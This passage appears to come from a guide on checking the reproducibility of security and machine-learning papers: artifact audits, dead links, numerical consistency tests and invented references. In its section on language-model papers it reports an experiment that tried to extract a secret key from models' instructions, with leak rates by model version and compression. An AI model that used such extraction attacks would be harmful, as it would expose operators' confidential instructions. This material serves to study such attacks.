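They also checked a sample of the badges that USENIX Security awarded in 2022. They could follow the committee's instructions for 19 papers and agreed with its badges for 15. Most disagreements arose because the committee had access to files that the public did not, or because some software had since changed. A badge is therefore good evidence that the code worked for someone on a particular date, but a reader may not be able to get it to work today.

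### Two conferences with committees and two without

ACSAC and WiSec, two smaller security conferences, have had artifact evaluation since 2017, which gives a longer record. In 2025, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, by Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, compared them with AsiaCCS and EuroS&P, two similar conferences without artifact evaluation. The study covered all 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023, in every area of security, and again gave each artifact an hour of debugging.

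The audit reports that 579 papers, or 29%, had artifacts, though other totals in the paper are lower. About 35% of the artifacts ran. Only 78 papers, or 3.9%, had an artifact that ran and was designed to regenerate the paper's results. Rates for machine-learning papers were similar to those at the leading conferences. Of 324 machine-learning papers, 36% had artifacts, compared with 40% in the earlier audit, and 39% of those artifacts ran, compared with 44%.

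The share of papers with code rose from 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023, and the share with code that ran rose from 1% to 21%. Some of the second increase must come from age, since the 2013 code had ten more years to break. Because more papers now release code, its absence can be slightly stronger evidence against a claim. If only half of sound papers lack code, its absence can lower a claim's probability from 50% to as little as 33%, where the earlier floor was 37.5%.

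At ACSAC, evaluated artifacts ran more often than those that had not been evaluated. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 7 to 54 percentage points. At WiSec the interval was −18 to 27 points, so the team concluded that evaluation had improved artifacts at ACSAC but not at WiSec. A plausible reason, they suggest, is that the ACSAC committee spends a month working through problems with authors, who can fix their code and try again, whereas the WiSec committee tests what it receives and reports the outcome.

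The figures support this only weakly. The WiSec interval includes 27 points, which would be a large improvement. The midpoint of the ACSAC interval is about 26 points higher than WiSec's, but the margin of error on that gap is about 33 points, so the conferences may not differ at all. Authors also chose whether to submit, as at USENIX Security, so they may have submitted the code that would have run anyway.

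Olszewski and colleagues also found badges that did not match what was online. One paper had a badge for an available artifact but linked to an empty GitHub repository. Another had all three badges, but its public artifact produced only some supplementary figures. Of the 22 artifacts with a badge for reproduced results, about two-thirds still ran, about a quarter did not, and the rest needed special equipment or software. Some artifacts were better than their badges indicated, perhaps because the authors had asked for lower ones.

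Good instructions seem to help. Nearly half of the repositories with complete instructions ran, but only a fifth of those with an empty instruction file did. Running the code can also be risky. One artifact switched off a security feature of the operating system and never switched it back on, with no warning in the instructions. Anyone who runs a stranger's research code should use a machine or sealed-off environment that they don't mind losing.

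### One failed rerun in detail

Audits of this size can give each artifact only a line in a table. *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis* (Moulton, McCully and Hastings, 2024) describes a single attempt in more detail. The attempt was to reproduce the results of a survey on certified robustness, a family of methods for proving that small changes to an input, such as a few altered pixels, cannot change a neural network's answer. The survey's testing software was public, so the results looked easy to reproduce.

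Several of the required packages were no longer available or would not install. The code depended on TensorFlow 1, which needed an old version of Python. The team's modern graphics card did not work with the old software, so they found a computer with the same model of card used in the survey. The tests used up all of that machine's memory. The team set aside 64 gigabytes of disk space to compensate, but the program then tried to allocate 18.5 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card that had 8. They eventually ran 16 of the tests, "more or less" successfully.

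They compared five accuracy figures with the published ones.

| Test | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.05% | 95% |
| Adv1 | 98.00% | 98% |
| Cadv1 | 96.89% | 96% |
| Adv3 | 83.27% | 78% |
| Cadv3 | 35.87% | 28% |

Moulton and colleagues may be too harsh in calling some of these differences "quite profound" and taking them as a sign that the survey is hard to reproduce. All five of their own figures are whole percentages, as one would expect if each test used only 100 images. With 100 images, chance gives a standard deviation of about 4 points for an accuracy of 83% and about 5 points for one of 36%, so it could produce even the two largest gaps, of 5 and 8 points. A rerun on more images would settle whether the differences are due to chance.

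This case shows how much a "did not run" in an audit can conceal. The software would have failed under a one-hour limit, although the authors had released it and part of it still worked. Nothing the team encountered gave any reason to doubt the survey's results.

### Papers about language models

Most of the papers in these audits came out before language models were common in security research. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed all 72 papers centered on such models at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine faults that can mislead readers or prevent a rerun, but they did not run any of the code. Every paper had at least one fault, and authors discussed only 16% of the faults found.

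The most common fault, in 53 of the 72 papers (74%), was giving too little detail for an outsider to know exactly which model the authors had tested. None of the 53 mentioned this as a problem. Another nine papers had the fault in part.

Evertz and colleagues measured how much results can depend on the version of a model. They gave models a secret key with instructions not to reveal it, then made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, released under the same name a few months apart, revealed the key in 4.6% and 16.1% of attempts. That gap is far too large to be chance. For GPT-4, the rates were 9.6% and 8.1%, a difference that chance could explain.

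The same applies to models that anyone can download. People often compress these by storing their numbers less precisely (quantization). CodeLlama, a model for writing code, revealed the key in 18% of attempts when uncompressed and 70% when most compressed. A paper that reports an attack success rate for "CodeLlama 7b" without mentioning compression could be describing either version.

If about three-quarters of sound papers also fail to identify the model, the likelihood ratio for this fault is at most 1.36. But the fault makes the result much harder for an outsider to check. If a rerun gives 16% where the paper has 5%, the outsider cannot tell whether the authors made a mistake or tested a different version of the model.

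The only audit of newer work so far is small and exploratory. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) examined 104 papers from 2023 to 2026 that use language models or agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) to confirm that software has security holes. Of these, 59 (57%) had an accessible artifact. Chen ran the artifacts of 18 papers, and 10 completed the procedure their authors described. Repairing the software environment without changing the code raised the number to 11. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The figures look better than those in the older audits, but the artifacts were newer, and completing a procedure is an easier test than reproducing the published result.

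### How links die, and what happens to appendices

The best figures on link rot, the gradual loss of pages that papers link to, come from software engineering. In *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,487 artifacts from papers at four leading conferences, tried every link by hand, and found that 9.4% of the links were dead.

| Year of paper | Dead links |
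|---|---|
| 2017 | 29.8% |
| 2018 | 22.6% |
| 2019 | 5.2% |
| 2020 | 4.3% |
| 2021 | 1.8% |
| 2022 | 4.8% |

The share of dead links varied widely by host. It was 32.6% for temporary storage such as Dropbox and Google Drive, and 11.8% for personal homepages. It was 6.4% for GitHub and 7.1% for archives such as Zenodo, which are meant to keep research material permanently. GitHub's slightly lower share is surprising, because owners can delete their repositories at any time, but the difference is small and may not mean much.

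Older papers have lost more of their links partly because their artifacts were hosted in different places. In 2017, 56% of artifacts were on personal or institutional sites or temporary drives, but by 2022 only 20% were. The table is therefore not a forecast that papers from 2022 will have lost 30% of their links by 2027. Age also seems to matter. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that checked links in 2019 and found 5.4% of artifacts from 2018 papers gone. Their own later check found 22.6% gone. The two studies covered slightly different conferences, but most of the loss apparently happened after the first year.

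Olszewski and colleagues found 56 broken links to code at the four smaller conferences, more than half of them from the most recent four years. Authors have been adding many more links than they used to, so this doesn't mean that newer links break faster.

Even when a link works, the artifact may have changed since publication. More than half of the GitHub artifacts from ICSE 2022, one of the conferences in the link-rot study, changed after the conference. The changes may only be bug fixes or better instructions, but the link opens the newest version by default, which may not be the one that produced the published numbers. Someone who reruns an artifact and gets a different result should check its history before concluding that the paper is wrong.

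None of these audits measures how often papers cite an appendix that is missing from their file, so they give no base rate for that fault in machine learning. Crowder and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They found that of 96 studies of computer users whose data was accessible, 53 shared it only in an appendix to the paper. This protects the data from dead links as long as the appendix stays with the paper. Five of the seven user studies at CCS instead put their codebooks (lists of the themes found in interviews) behind an external link, possibly because the conference's 15-page limit includes appendices. A preprint that reproduces only the main text would lose an appendix but might keep the link.

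### What these audits leave open

Olszewski and colleagues say that they did not check whether the papers' code was correct and that errors in it would carry over into their reruns. Suppose the script for the role-play attack counts an answer as a success whenever the judge model fails to respond. Anyone who reruns it with the same unreliable judge may well get a figure close to 62 again, and the result will count as reproduced. Somebody has to read the code or the saved answers to find the mistake.

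Leaked test data causes the same problem. Evertz and colleagues trained models to spot insecure code and deliberately included a fifth of the test questions in the training data. The models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. Another team that used the same files would get the same inflated score. Evertz and colleagues also reviewed 72 papers and found that two-thirds had leakage or probably did, although in more than half of those cases they inferred it from dates and had no direct proof.

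Chen goes further than most auditors by using patched counterfactuals. This means running an artifact against a version of the program in which the security hole it is supposed to demonstrate has been fixed. If the artifact still reports success, it detected something else. Chen applied this check to 30 benchmark cases in which the artifact had given a positive signal. Attack papers on chatbots could include a similar check, such as running the judge on answers known to be harmless and counting how many it marks as successes.

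A dead link is evidence against a paper's result only if careless teams' links break more often than careful teams' links. These audits do not test whether this happens.

The audits also don't show whether unsound papers lack code, data or a model version more often than sound ones, so their figures can give only an upper bound on the likelihood ratio.

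## Checking a paper's tables, numbers and references against each other

A reader who has only the PDF can still check whether numbers that describe the same experiment are consistent with one another. These checks take a few minutes and need no help from the authors. They can also support firmer conclusions than a missing repository can. If no whole-number count out of the stated total would give the printed rate, then either the rate or the description of the experiment is wrong, and the reader can conclude this without knowing how common such errors are.

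### Rates that no count can produce

Suppose a preprint reports that a defence cut the success rate of attacks on a chatbot to 3.2%, measured on 200 test prompts. That rate would need 6.4 successes, but six successes make 3.0% and seven make 3.5%.

The authors may still have reported their result correctly. If they ran the test five times, 32 successes in 1,000 attempts give exactly 3.2%. If the judge model returned no verdict on some prompts and the authors dropped those, 6 successes out of 185 to 190 prompts also round to 3.2%. In both cases the paper has left out the number of attempts used to calculate the percentage.

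Other entries in the table can narrow this down. Suppose the next two rates are 7.5% and 11.8%, and the authors ran each test once and dropped the same prompts every time. The largest number of scored prompts that fits all three rates is 187, so at least 13 are missing. The true success rate is 3.0% if those 13 attacks all failed and 9.5% if they all succeeded, in which case the defence is much weaker than the paper claims.

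This kind of check comes from psychology, where Brown and Heathers (2017) described it in *The GRIM Test*, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". When 25 people each give a whole-number rating, the mean has to be a multiple of 0.04, so a mean of 3.51 cannot be right. Brown and Heathers could test 71 of 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. Of these, 36 appeared to have at least one impossible mean, and 16 had several. It is hard to believe that half of those articles reached false conclusions. A failed check proves that something in a paper is wrong, but if half of sound papers fail one somewhere, a failure can at most double the odds that the paper's main claim is false.

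The check becomes less useful as the test set grows. There are 1,001 percentages with one decimal place from 0.0% to 100.0%, and 200 prompts can produce 201 of them, so an arbitrary percentage fails about four times in five. With 500 prompts it fails about half the time, and with 1,000 or more it always passes. Twelve arbitrary percentages would all fit 200 prompts less than once in 200 million tries, so a table of twelve rates that all fit is good evidence that somebody calculated them from counts out of 200, though the counts themselves could be invented.

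Psychologists have a similar tool for p-values called statcheck, written by Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten. It finds the test statistics in an article, recalculates the p-values and flags any that disagree. For example, a z-score of 1.80 gives a two-sided p-value of 0.072. If an article reports 0.036 instead, the authors may have made a mistake, or they may have used a one-sided test, which halves the p-value, bringing it below the usual threshold of 0.05.

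Papers about attacks on chatbots seldom report z-scores, but some give margins of error, which readers can recalculate in the same way. For 62 successes in 100 independent attempts, the 95% margin is about 9.5 points either way. If a paper reports this result as "62% ± 1", the "± 1" must be something else, perhaps the spread between repeated runs on the same requests. That spread shows how steady the chatbot is, but it is a poor guide to how well the attack would work on new requests.

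### Scores that no set of predictions can produce

Many safety papers test a classifier, such as a filter that sorts prompts into harmful and harmless. These papers are easier to check because one experiment yields several scores. Sensitivity is the share of harmful prompts the filter catches, specificity is the share of harmless prompts it lets through, and accuracy is the share of all prompts it gets right. All three come from a confusion matrix, a table of four counts showing how many prompts of each kind the filter got right and wrong. A reader who knows how many harmful and harmless prompts there were needs only one count for each kind to work out the other two.

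*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) presents a test of whether any confusion matrix could have produced the reported scores.

Suppose a paper tests a filter on 100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and reports a sensitivity of 90.0%, a specificity of 95.0% and an accuracy of 92.5%. Each score is possible by itself, since the filter could have got 90 out of 100, 285 out of 300 or 370 out of 400 right. But 90 and 285 add up to 375, which makes the accuracy 93.75%. No other counts round to the reported sensitivity and specificity, so the three scores can't all be correct.

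The reader can then look for a change that would make the numbers fit. The average of 90% and 95%, known as the balanced accuracy, is 92.5%, so the authors may have printed the right number under the wrong name. Or the test set may have contained 200 prompts of each kind, in which case the paper misdescribes its data. Fazekas and Kovács stress that their test never raises a false alarm by chance, but say that an inconsistency can lie in either the scores or the assumed set-up, so a reader who assumes the wrong set-up can find an inconsistency that isn't in the paper.

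Their program, mlscorecheck, tries every possible number of correctly identified positives. For each, it calculates how many negatives the classifier must have got right to produce each reported score, allowing for rounding. The scores are consistent if, for at least one number of positives, the same whole number of negatives fits them all. The program covers 20 common scores and is quick even for test sets with millions of items.

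Averaged scores are harder to check. In cross-validation, researchers split their data into several parts, called folds, test on each fold in turn and average the results, so one published score summarizes several confusion matrices. Five folds with about ten positive and ten negative items each allow some ten billion combinations of matrices. The program handles these with integer programming, a method for solving equations and inequalities in whole numbers, but only for accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy.

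The reader also has to know how the authors averaged their scores, which many papers don't report. In an example by Fazekas and Kovács, the accuracy is 0.829 whether one averages the five folds' scores or computes a single score from their pooled counts. But the diagnostic odds ratio, a score used in medicine, is 28.0 by the first method and 19.7 by the second.

Another of their examples contains what looks like a misprint. For 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative items, they give an accuracy of 0.6801, an F1 score of 0.4004 and a negative predictive value (the share of "negative" answers that are right) of 0.9401. They report two solutions, with 743 positives and either 4,031 or 4,032 negatives classified correctly. But 743 + 4,031 correct answers out of 7,000 give an accuracy of 0.6820, and no confusion matrix fits the three printed scores. An accuracy of 0.6821 would fit both solutions, so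 one digit is probably wrong. The error doesn't undermine the method, which anyone can verify by hand, but it shows that even a sound paper can contain an impossible number.

The method has found more serious problems. In *mlscorecheck*, Kovács and Fazekas (2023) describe using it on more than 100 papers about detecting blood vessels in retinal images. Authors had treated the circular field of view differently, so most of the papers ranked algorithms by scores that were not comparable. In another field, 11 papers had overstated how accurately premature birth could be predicted. A different team reimplemented all 11 methods and traced the problem to a misuse of oversampling, which means adding synthetic examples of the rarer outcome. Kovács and Fazekas say their program can detect this fault from the published scores alone.

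Similarly, the overall success rate in a table of attack results should equal total successes divided by total prompts. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of 150 prompts about fraud and 80% of 50 prompts about malware. That makes 60 plus 40 successes, or 50% of the 200 prompts. If the abstract gives 60%, the authors have averaged the two percentages without weighting them by the number of prompts, which makes their attack look stronger than it is.

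### A recount of the security audit

Olszewski and colleagues audited machine-learning security papers and sorted the artifacts from each conference into four outcomes. For every conference, the four counts add up to one more than the stated total.

| | USENIX Security | CCS | IEEE S&P | NDSS | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not run | 53 | 53 | 30 | 30 | 166 |
| Ran, same results | 21 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 59 |
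| Ran, different results | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Ran, something missing | 16 | 22 | 20 | 8 | 66 |
| Sum of the four counts | 93 | 97 | 62 | 50 | 302 |
| Stated total | 92 | 96 | 61 | 49 | 298 |

Four independent errors would probably differ in size or direction, so these may have a single cause. Perhaps one artifact from each conference ended up in two categories, or a script added one to a count.

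There is a second mismatch in the percentages. The paper says that 18% of the artifacts ran but had something missing, whereas 66 out of 298 is 22%, the figure Olszewski gave in his 2024 talk. The paper divides a "remaining 22%" into 4% with different results and 18% with something missing. Possibly somebody mistook the 22% for the total of both groups and subtracted the 4%. That would also explain why the paper says in one place that 44% of the artifacts ran and in another that 42% did.

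A reader can check whether these discrepancies matter by recalculating the shares under each possible explanation. If the counts are right and the totals are one too low, 55.0% of the artifacts did not run. That share is 54.4% if the "did not run" count is one too high at each conference, and 55.7% if the extra artifact belongs in some other category. The share that gave the reported results is between 18.5% and 19.8%, and the share with something missing is between 20.8% and 22.1%. Under every explanation, more than half of the artifacts did not run and about a fifth reproduced their paper's results. Only the 18% figure needs to be dropped, because none of the explanations produces it.

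Small categories are less stable. The printed counts give a match rate of 84% among the artifacts whose results the auditors could compare. But the number of artifacts with different results could be anywhere from 7 to 11, so the match rate could be anywhere from 83% to 89%.

The paper also gives two counts of papers without code, 446 in the text and 441 in a figure. Subtracting the 298 papers with code from 744 gives 446, so that count includes the few papers whose authors offered code only on request. Using 441 instead of 446 raises the highest possible likelihood ratio for missing code from 1.67 to 1.69.

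The reader can handle any mismatch the same way, by listing the plausible explanations and recalculating the paper's conclusion under each. If the conclusion holds every time, the mismatch is only a sign of carelessness, though a careless paper may also have errors the reader can't see. Suppose instead that the role-play preprint gives 62% in the abstract and 54% in the table, and claims to beat an older attack that scored 58%. The new attack beats the older one only if 62% is correct, so the paper doesn't support the claim until the authors say which figure is right. Either figure still supports the weaker claim that the attack often works.

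Olszewski and colleagues have released the scripts that draw their figures and a spreadsheet with their assessment of every paper, so anyone who needs exact counts can look there for the four extra artifacts. If a preprint came without data, its authors would have to explain such a discrepancy themselves.

### Comparing a paper with its code

When authors release code, readers can also compare it with the text, even if nobody can get it to run. A paper-code discrepancy is a difference between what the paper says was done and what the code does. Finding one means reading a whole repository alongside the paper, which few referees have time for, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it.

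The main test is by Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*. They found 92 real discrepancies in 72 papers, using 10,636 complaints that users had posted on GitHub and 171 reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a paper. They also had GPT-5 plant another 543 discrepancies by altering the code of 204 papers.

They counted only differences between paper and code that affect the science, which excluded ordinary bugs and default settings that a user can change to match the paper. In one real example, a paper describes a network in which two calculated quantities scale and shift the values in each layer. The code first squeezes both quantities into the range between 0 and 1, a step the paper does not mention.

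Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models the papers and code and asked them to list discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones (43 of 92). GPT-5 found 70% of the planted ones, but it had planted them itself, which gave it an advantage. Stronger models have come out since, so the best rate today may well be higher.

To measure false alarms, the two researchers took 20 papers in their own fields and checked by hand the models' reports that did not match a known discrepancy. About 6% of these reports were wrong for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14% for GPT-5 and 33% for GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model that anyone can download. When they were wrong, the models had typically misread an ambiguous sentence in the paper or missed that a variable had different names in the text and the code. A person still has to check each report.

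The hand check also brought the total number of known discrepancies in the 20 papers to 129, an average of more than six each. These papers were in the collection because somebody had already found or planted a discrepancy, so other papers may have fewer. Some of the repositories in the collection were also other people's reimplementations. Even so, if most sound papers have at least one discrepancy, finding one is weak evidence against a paper. The reader also needs to know whether the result would change if the code did what the paper says, and finding out usually takes a rerun.

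When a model checks a paper and finds no discrepancies, the reader learns little. Suppose a paper has a 50% chance of containing a meaningful discrepancy, and the model finds such discrepancies 46.7% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds none, the chance falls only to about 35%.

The models were worst at finding important steps that are in the code but missing from the paper, which are the discrepancies that matter most to a suspicious reader. A model can search the code for a step the paper describes, but to find an omitted one it has to pick out the detail that produced the result from hundreds that no paper would mention. Most models also did worse on papers from 2025, which were largely too recent to have been in their training data, so a preprint from last week is likely to be at least as hard.

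Language models can also look for errors in a paper's text alone. Baumgärtner and Gurevych describe a system by Bianchi and colleagues (2025) that searched published AI papers for wrong calculations in tables, faulty equations and similar inconsistencies. People who checked its findings found that it was fairly precise but missed many errors. It found more errors per paper in recent years. Two other teams planted errors that invalidated a paper's key claims, and the models they tested missed most of them. This suggests using a model to find places to check, but not counting it in a paper's favour if the model finds no errors.

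### References that lead nowhere

A reader can check any paper's references, even if it has no tables or code. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often authors cite works that a language model has invented. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science) and PubMed Central (published biomedical articles).

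The team searched for each title in two large databases of research papers and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to help remove references to sources such as news articles and repair titles that the software had extracted badly. This left 1.54% unmatched. They looked those up in Google Scholar and accepted a title if it had a clear record there or if several papers cited it.

Some references still had no match, but they were not necessarily invented. Papers from before ChatGPT also contain untraceable references, because of misspelled titles and obscure sources. The team therefore took the rate of untraceable references before late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess.

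| Collection | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues put the number of invented references for 2025 at 146,932. Despite its six digits, this is an estimate of how many more references had no match than one would expect from earlier years, and nobody has a list of that many fakes. Part of the figure is a projection that assumes the trends continued to December.

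The number for SSRN looks too low. If its 26.8 million references cover the same years as arXiv's, they average about 390,000 a month, and 1.91% of that is roughly 7,500, ten times the printed figure. Perhaps many of the newest papers' reference lists were not yet in the database, or the count is wrong. The 1.91% is plausible because the share of SSRN papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by two percentage points, which would account for about half of it. Correcting the count would raise the yearly total, so the conclusion that there were well over 100,000 invented references still holds.

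The total could also be too low because the team's method accepts an invented reference as real once Google Scholar lists it, which can happen after several papers have copied it from each other. The team found a growing number of such entries. A reader who looks up a suspicious title should therefore look for the work itself, or at least a publisher's or library's record of it, and not just other papers that cite it.

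Most papers with invented references have only a few. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Papers with invented references tended to come from small teams whose members had published less. These patterns fit the idea that inexperienced authors ask a language model for sources and do not check all of them. They do not suggest that a typical paper with an invented reference is invented throughout.

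Data on rejected papers provide some evidence that invented references are more common in papers with other faults. The team had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in these were invented. The paper reports this as 4.5 times the rate for accepted manuscripts, although the accepted rate of 0.39% would make it 5.6 times. The moderators were not systematically checking reference lists, so they had mostly rejected these manuscripts for other reasons. But a rejected paper may still have correct results, so this comparison cannot show how much more common invented references are in papers with false results.

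An estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. The team also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there after peer review. Publication in a journal therefore does not mean that anyone has looked up a paper's sources.

*GhostCite* (2026) covers literature closer to AI safety: 56,381 papers from eight leading AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Its automated check flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million references as potentially problematic, or roughly one in 870. This rate is not comparable with the arXiv estimate because it is a raw count of poor matches, with no baseline subtracted. The study also tested whether language models could judge if references were real, and they were right only 38% of the time on average, compared with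 50% for guessing. A library database or the publisher's site is therefore a better way to check a reference than asking a chatbot.

Looking up titles can show only that the cited works exist. Zhao and colleagues think authors more often cite a real paper for a claim it does not support, and no reliable automatic test for this exists yet. If the role-play preprint cites a study to show that its judge model agrees with human graders, the reader has to check whether that study tested the same judge on the same kind of answers.

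## Rebuilding results with and without the authors' code

Comparing a paper's numbers with one another can expose a mistake, but only repeating the experiment shows whether the result can be reproduced. Repeating experiments can also help show whether papers without code are less sound than papers with it, which the security audits left open. That requires trying to rebuild the results of many papers of both kinds and comparing the success rates.

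In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes trying, on his own, to implement the methods of 255 machine-learning papers between 2012 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. The oldest paper was from 1984, and most of the attempts were for a software library he was writing. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* argues for ignoring the authors' code on the grounds that a paper should explain what made its result possible. If nobody can get the result without that code, the explanation may be incomplete. The code may also contain bugs that improve the result.

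Raff counted a paper as rebuilt if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He was lenient about very large improvements, so if authors claimed that their method was 700 times faster than an older one, 300 times was good enough. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones.

### Which features of a paper predicted success

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested separately whether each was associated with success. Five of the features concern what the authors released, stated or were willing to explain.

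| Feature | Rebuilt when present | Rebuilt when absent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix | 60 of 101 (59%) | 102 of 154 (66%) | 0.33 |
| Authors' code released | 92 of 136 (68%) | 70 of 119 (59%) | 0.18 |
| Public data | 138 of 213 (65%) | 24 of 41 (59%) | 0.56 |
| Hyperparameters stated | 138 of 192 (72%) | 21 of 55 (38%) | 0.000008 |
| Authors answered his questions | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 24 (4%) | 0.00000006 |

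Papers with an appendix were no easier to rebuild. The papers that Raff found hardest to follow were three to six pages shorter than the others, which suggests that authors had cut details to fit a page limit, but an appendix did not seem to make up for this. These counts compare papers that had an appendix with papers that never had one, so they don't show how hard it is to rebuild a paper that cites a missing appendix.

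The 9-point gap for released code could easily be chance. The data fit any true difference from about 3 points in the wrong direction to 21 in the right one, so they don't rule out a useful effect either. (Raff's main table gives a p-value of 0.213 for this comparison and his appendix gives 0.184. The printed counts yield the second figure, and the conclusion is the same with both.)

Stated hyperparameters made a much clearer difference. So did tables, perhaps because they give an outsider exact numbers to aim for. Papers with more equations per page were harder to rebuild. With 26 tests, though, about one would pass the usual significance threshold by chance, and the results for tables (p = 0.010) and equations (p = 0.004) would not be significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

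Raff rebuilt the results of 23 of the 57 papers (40%) that summarised their algorithm as a terse list of steps, compared with 58 of the 79 (73%) that had no pseudocode. He also succeeded more often with mainly empirical papers (66 of 80) than with mainly theoretical ones (31 of 84). Because he tested each feature separately, we can't tell from his results whether stating hyperparameters helps in itself or is just more common in empirical papers.

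Readability had the strongest relationship with whether Raff could rebuild a paper. He rebuilt all 45 papers that he rated "excellent" and only 14 of the 75 that he rated "low". But he based the rating on how many times he had to read a paper before he thought his implementation was complete, so it partly reflects how the attempt went, and a reader cannot use it to predict whether a new preprint can be rebuilt.

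A reader who predicted success for all 255 papers would have been right for 63.5% of them. Predicting success only for papers that fully state their hyperparameters, and failure for the rest, would have been right for 69%. Doing the same with released code would have been right for 55%, which is worse than trusting every paper.

### What the counts imply about missing code

Raff counted failures as well as successes, so his data give an estimate of the likelihood ratio for missing code, whereas the audits gave only an upper bound. Of the 93 papers he could not rebuild, 49 (53%) had no released code, compared with 70 of the 162 (43%) that he could. The ratio is 1.22, which would lower a reader's belief from 50% to 45%. Given the number of papers, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.94 to 1.58. For unstated hyperparameters, the ratio is 2.8, which would lower belief from 50% to 26%.

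These ratios measure whether Raff could rebuild a paper, and a paper he couldn't rebuild may still be right. He writes that he rarely suspected a result of being false. He didn't record why each attempt failed, but he remembers unclear notation, omitted steps, missing settings, and equations whose derivatives he had to work out himself. A missing setting makes a correct result harder to rebuild, so the ratio for correctness is probably closer to 1 than 2.8.

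Raff's selection of papers may also have made released code look more useful than it was. He excluded any paper if he had looked at the authors' code before reproducing the results. Only papers with released code could be excluded this way, and he presumably looked most often when he was stuck, so the group with code may be missing some likely failures. The real gap could therefore be smaller than 9 points.

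All the results depend on one man's skills and interests. Many of the papers described well-known algorithms that other people had already implemented, and he could consult lecture notes about them. He rebuilt 27 of 28 papers on deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's chatbots, but none of the six on Bayesian methods. He warns against reading much into such differences because he wasn't an expert in every topic. He also rebuilt none of the ten papers that needed a cluster of computers, although he had access to one. Current work on large language models may therefore be harder to rebuild than his record with deep learning papers from before 2018 suggests.

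Whether a paper counted as a failure also depended on when he stopped trying. His longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off. If he had given up after four, he would have counted that paper as a failure.

### Writing to the authors

Raff wrote to authors about 50 of the papers he tried to rebuild. He nearly always succeeded when they replied and nearly always failed when they didn't. He rebuilt only 23 of the 50 (46%), compared with 68% of the rest, which suggests that he wrote mostly about difficult papers.

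Part of the explanation must be that authors told him what he needed to know. He suggests that a reply may also have made him try harder. Authors who know that their result is weak may be less willing to answer questions, but authors also ignore email because they are busy or have changed jobs. The counts don't show which of these causes mattered, so silence should lower belief in a result by much less than the factor of 20 they seem to imply. They do suggest that emailing the authors is one of the best uses of ten minutes when a preprint is missing its method.

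### Using the authors' code when it exists

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues used the original authors' code wherever they could find it, unlike Raff. They selected the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 needed data or hardware they could not get. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 and did not contact any authors.

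| Released material | Papers | Every completed experiment matched | Some matched | None matched | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team reproduced 86% of the papers with code and data at least in part, and 33% of those with data only. If code made no difference, a split this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. For full successes against all other outcomes, that figure is only about 0.4%, but "full success" is a loose category. Because the team judged only the experiments they completed, one paper with ten experiments counts as a full success because the single one they completed matched. Another paper counts as a partial success, although they completed all 46 of its experiments and about 34 matched.

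In the preprint of Gundersen and colleagues' study, a table contradicts the text. The text reports six full successes, but the table marks only one paper as a full success. The table also lists another paper as a failure, although the same row shows that none of its completed experiments failed. The version published at the AAAI conference has a corrected table that matches the totals in the text. So the preprint's conclusions were based on the right figures, and a reader could have guessed this from the table's other columns.

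Raff rebuilt papers without using their code, and those that came with code were only slightly easier to rebuild, if at all. Gundersen and colleagues ran the code, and the papers that came with it did much better. The simplest explanation for the difference is that code helps because people can run it, and that authors who release code don't write much sounder or clearer papers than authors who don't. This is only a plausible reading, because the two studies used different papers, time limits and definitions of success. It fits the earlier conclusion that missing code mostly leaves readers with less support for a claim and is little evidence that the claim is wrong.

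Gundersen and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion that badly documented or incomplete code is not a problem as long as authors share some of it, because they could usually reproduce papers with these faults. But they could find such faults only in papers that shared code, and they reproduced six of those seven, so the comparison is mostly between papers with code and papers without it. They also fitted a statistical model with 20 types of problem to 22 papers and tested it on the same 22. Its 91% accuracy means very little, because a model with so many variables can fit almost any set of outcomes for so few papers.

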